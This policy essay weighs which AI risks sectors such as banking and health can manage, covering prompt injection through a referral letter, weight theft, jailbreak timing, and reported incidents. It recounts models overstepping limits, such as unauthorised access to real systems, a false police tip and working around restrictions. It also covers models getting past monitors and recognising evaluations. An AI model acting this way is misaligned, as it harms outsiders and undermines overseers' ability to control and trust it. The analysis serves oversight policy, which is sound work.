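A bank's customer data can leak from the bank's own product or from the model developer's servers. The bank can log access to its product and avoid sending unnecessary account numbers. If thieves break into the developer's servers, the bank will probably learn of the theft from the developer, as the Commerce Department learned from Microsoft that hackers had read its email. Because the customers are its own and its regulator will hold it responsible, the bank has a strong reason to demand prompt notice in its contract with the developer. A banking profile can handle this risk if the developer also has a duty to report leaks.

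### Instructions hidden in documents

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the hospital's appointment agent reads it and sends patients' records to the attacker. The victims are the hospital's own patients, and the hospital might notice the unusual message. It could have prevented the loss by limiting whom the agent can contact, and a health profile could require that limit.

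The attacker might instead use the agent to send fake invoices to other companies. The hospital's patients would then lose nothing, and the companies that pay the invoices have no relationship with the health regulator. The same hidden instruction may also work on a bank's product, but neither the hospital nor the bank would know that. The developer is most likely to notice because it can compare requests from both.

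A sector can therefore be responsible for part of this risk, but a shared baseline would have to cover the duties of both deployers and developers, because an attacker who succeeds in one sector can then try another.

### Stolen weights

A bank can't tell from a model's answers whether somebody has copied the weights. Only the organisation that stores the weights can watch for theft or make it harder. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to comply with dangerous requests, so one theft can undo many of the developer's other controls.

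Developers have a commercial reason to protect weights that are very expensive to produce. But a developer's own loss could be much smaller than the harm to other people, so it may spend less on security than the public would want.

The entries change if a deployer keeps a copy of a closed model on its own machines, as a cloud company or a defence agency might. That deployer can observe a theft and help to prevent it, so it needs strong controls on the weights even if its own use of them is harmless. An office that uses its copy only to sort post could justify dropping most other controls, but it would still need to protect the weights. Theft isn't a risk for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

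### Help for attackers

Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report this, along with growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups have used AI tools in real cyberattacks. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because it includes observed misuse, although much of it comes from the companies' own security teams, who are best placed to see misuse of their services.

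If a staff member asked a hospital's drafting tool about growing pathogens, the hospital could notice and block the request. But an attacker could instead use general chatbots or downloaded models, which are easier to get, so even perfect controls at every hospital would leave most of the risk in place.

The safeguards on hosted models have improved. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once needed only minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement, but adds that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Having to spend several hours is a real obstacle for a casual user but would do little to hinder a hostile state.

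Open-weight models limit how long safeguards on closed models can help. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay an attacker by about half a year, after which similar abilities are available without a developer monitoring their use.

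The victims may well belong to a sector. If a hacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, patients suffer and the health regulator has good reason to care, but it can act only on the hospital, which may not use AI at all.

### Manipulation on a large scale

Bengio and colleagues also report that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. Its use in real influence campaigns is documented but not yet widespread, according to a summary of their work by the security company SOCRadar. The evidence of present harm is therefore weaker than for cyberattacks, and the experiments may overstate the effect of such content elsewhere because participants agree to read it.

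Some manipulation does belong to a sector. If a bank's sales assistant pressures customers into loans they can't afford, the bank has the transcripts and its regulator can punish it.

A political campaign that spreads across news sites and messaging apps is much harder to assign to a sector. Each message may look ordinary, like the accurate news summaries in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of disinformation. A social network may spot coordinated accounts on its own site, and a developer may spot a customer who asks for thousands of versions of one message, but neither sees the whole campaign. An election authority answers to the voters the campaign targets, but it usually has no power over AI developers.

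### When a model exceeds its instructions

The first seven rows involve an ordinary fault or a hostile person. In the last row, the model does something other than what the people running it want. Researchers call the extreme case loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report groups it with reliability problems under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*. Sectors have long experience of unreliable equipment, but a model, unlike a broken pump, may look for another way to finish the job.

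Evidence of milder cases grew in 2026. On 30 July the developer Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, so these cases are poor evidence that a model would knowingly attack a real company.

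Days later UK AISI reported an incident in its own tests. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

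### The false murder tip and other actions on real websites

The cases that Anthropic published on 9 October were less serious but closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
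- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything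 or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip is therefore weak evidence of a model defying its operators, because Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on live pages and had left a gap in the list of prohibited actions. The tip is a much better example of the problem with baselines, where people check the listed controls and nobody adds the missing one. The cases in which Claude worked around a restriction are closer to defiance. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model finds a way past an obstacle when it should stop.

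The police website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The department learned of it only when Anthropic made contact on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for the delay.

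The earlier incidents had also been difficult to detect. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access, but missed a fourth, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search found no further cases as serious. This is reassuring, but few hospitals or banks could carry out such a search, and the developer of a hosted model may not let them see everything they would need.

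A deployer's controls can help to some extent. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A hospital could do the same with a tool that only drafts summaries, but not with an agent that books appointments on other organisations' websites, because that agent needs web access to submit forms. Anthropic is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, a change that no deployer of a hosted model can make.

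In these cases, the people at risk were outsiders. The police department was not Anthropic's customer and had no part in the test. If a hospital's agent sent the police a false report, the health regulator might treat it as minor because no patient was hurt.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Most plans for controlling agents depend on a monitor, often a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and can block them. The monitor may also read the agent's visible reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

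In May 2026 the institute warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) that monitoring could get worse as AI develops. It based the warning on 25 interviews with experts, a review of research and internal analysis. Since then the institute has measured properties relevant to monitoring in new models before their release. The results, published on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), show that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

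Recent models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Recent models told to escape deliberately weak test environments were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The tests measure what models can do on request, so they don't show how often a model would hide something in ordinary use.

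Testing before release could also miss a dangerous ability because, as Bengio and colleagues warned in February, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In one of the institute's later tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. That makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it would behave in a hospital.

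Developers have responded to the summer's incidents mainly by tightening containment. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. Deployers whose sector profile requires them to "monitor the agent" must therefore do something that specialists with early access to the models find increasingly difficult. The profile can still require limits on an agent's access, which work whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning.

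### Stopping biological attacks at the DNA supplier

The best counterargument is that a dangerous answer from a model does no damage until somebody uses it, and companies can stop many attacks at that stage. Someone trying to make a virus will often need synthetic DNA, and a hacker needs a weakness in somebody's software. DNA suppliers can check orders and software companies can fix flaws, whichever AI model the attacker used, if any.

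DNA screening is the most developed example. A supplier compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. For years this was largely voluntary in the US. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

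Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report any order that the screening flags, and keep their records for at least eight years. The same purchasing rule covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. A certified machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

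This works as a common control, though it isn't called one, because the supplier does the screening and thousands of laboratories rely on it. The policy also avoids some of the weaknesses in the cybersecurity record, because NIST will test screening systems and suppliers itself, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

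### How much of the DNA market the policy reaches

The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it applies only where federal money is involved, so private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A future president could change the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

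Biosecurity experts interviewed by the journal *Science* welcomed the policy but listed further gaps, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the minimum length leaves a way round the screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy stops at the US border and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the old machines, but they don't have to. She also notes that people can modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

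Other countries may close part of the gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers. That seems likely for large exporters, but less likely for small suppliers that sell only at home.

Supporters of screening are themselves modest about what they can achieve soon. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, then just meeting both goals would give

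0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

of suppliers that screen and would recognise a dangerous order. The other 28% might fill it. The share of orders at risk could be much smaller, because a few large companies may handle most of the trade, but an attacker can look for the weakest supplier. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies that keep buyers from learning which suppliers those are.

Screening was always meant to be one of several safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) places it alongside controls on general-purpose models, biological data and specialised biological AI tools, and gives separate chapters to detecting outbreaks, tracing attackers and responding. Several of those other safeguards are also weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system structurally incapable of detecting and responding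 to certain classes of threats.

### Patching software faster

Software has a supplier who can fix it, so this defence also has someone responsible for it. The gap that UK AISI measured between closed and open models suggests that if only a closed model can find a flaw today, an open one may be able to find it four to seven months from now. A software company that uses the best models to search its own code could release a fix before then.

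A fix protects no one until customers install it. Some install it within hours, but others can't for years, like the FAA with air traffic systems it has judged unsustainable. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were already using, but its directive doesn't bind private companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to handle flaws and provide security updates, with most duties starting in December 2027. Old equipment whose maker has gone out of business will remain exposed in both the US and the EU.

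Fast patching also conflicts with caution about updates, which can cause outages, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update did in 2024. A hospital has to weigh the chance of an attack this week against the chance that the patch will stop its computers. A health-sector profile can help it decide which systems to patch first.

### Which rows this changes

The entry for biological and cyber attacks changes most and should be split into two rows. Part of the biological risk has an owner, because DNA suppliers can see a suspicious order and refuse it, although this defence won't be fully in force until late 2027 and will then cover only some buyers. The cyber risk has many owners, because each software supplier can fix its own product and each sector can make its members install the fixes, which sector bodies already know how to do.

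The last row changes a little. One group of Anthropic's cases involved a basic software flaw, and patching the server would have stopped the model just as it would have stopped a criminal. Marking the Philadelphia tip as spam was also a downstream defence, and it worked without anyone knowing that an AI had written the message. Such defences limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, but the people who run them cannot correct the model or warn its other users.

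Sector controls do less to limit large-scale manipulation. Social networks can remove groups of fake accounts, but persuasion doesn't depend on laboratory supplies that a seller could withhold or software flaws that a vendor could fix. Sector controls do nothing to prevent the theft of model weights, because the thief already has the model by the time a DNA supplier or software company becomes involved.

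Even the strongest of these defences needs information about what the models can do. NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, and NIST can't choose those tests well without knowing what the newest models can design. DNA suppliers and hospitals have no means of finding that out. A model's developer can test for it before release, or give a government institute enough access to do so.
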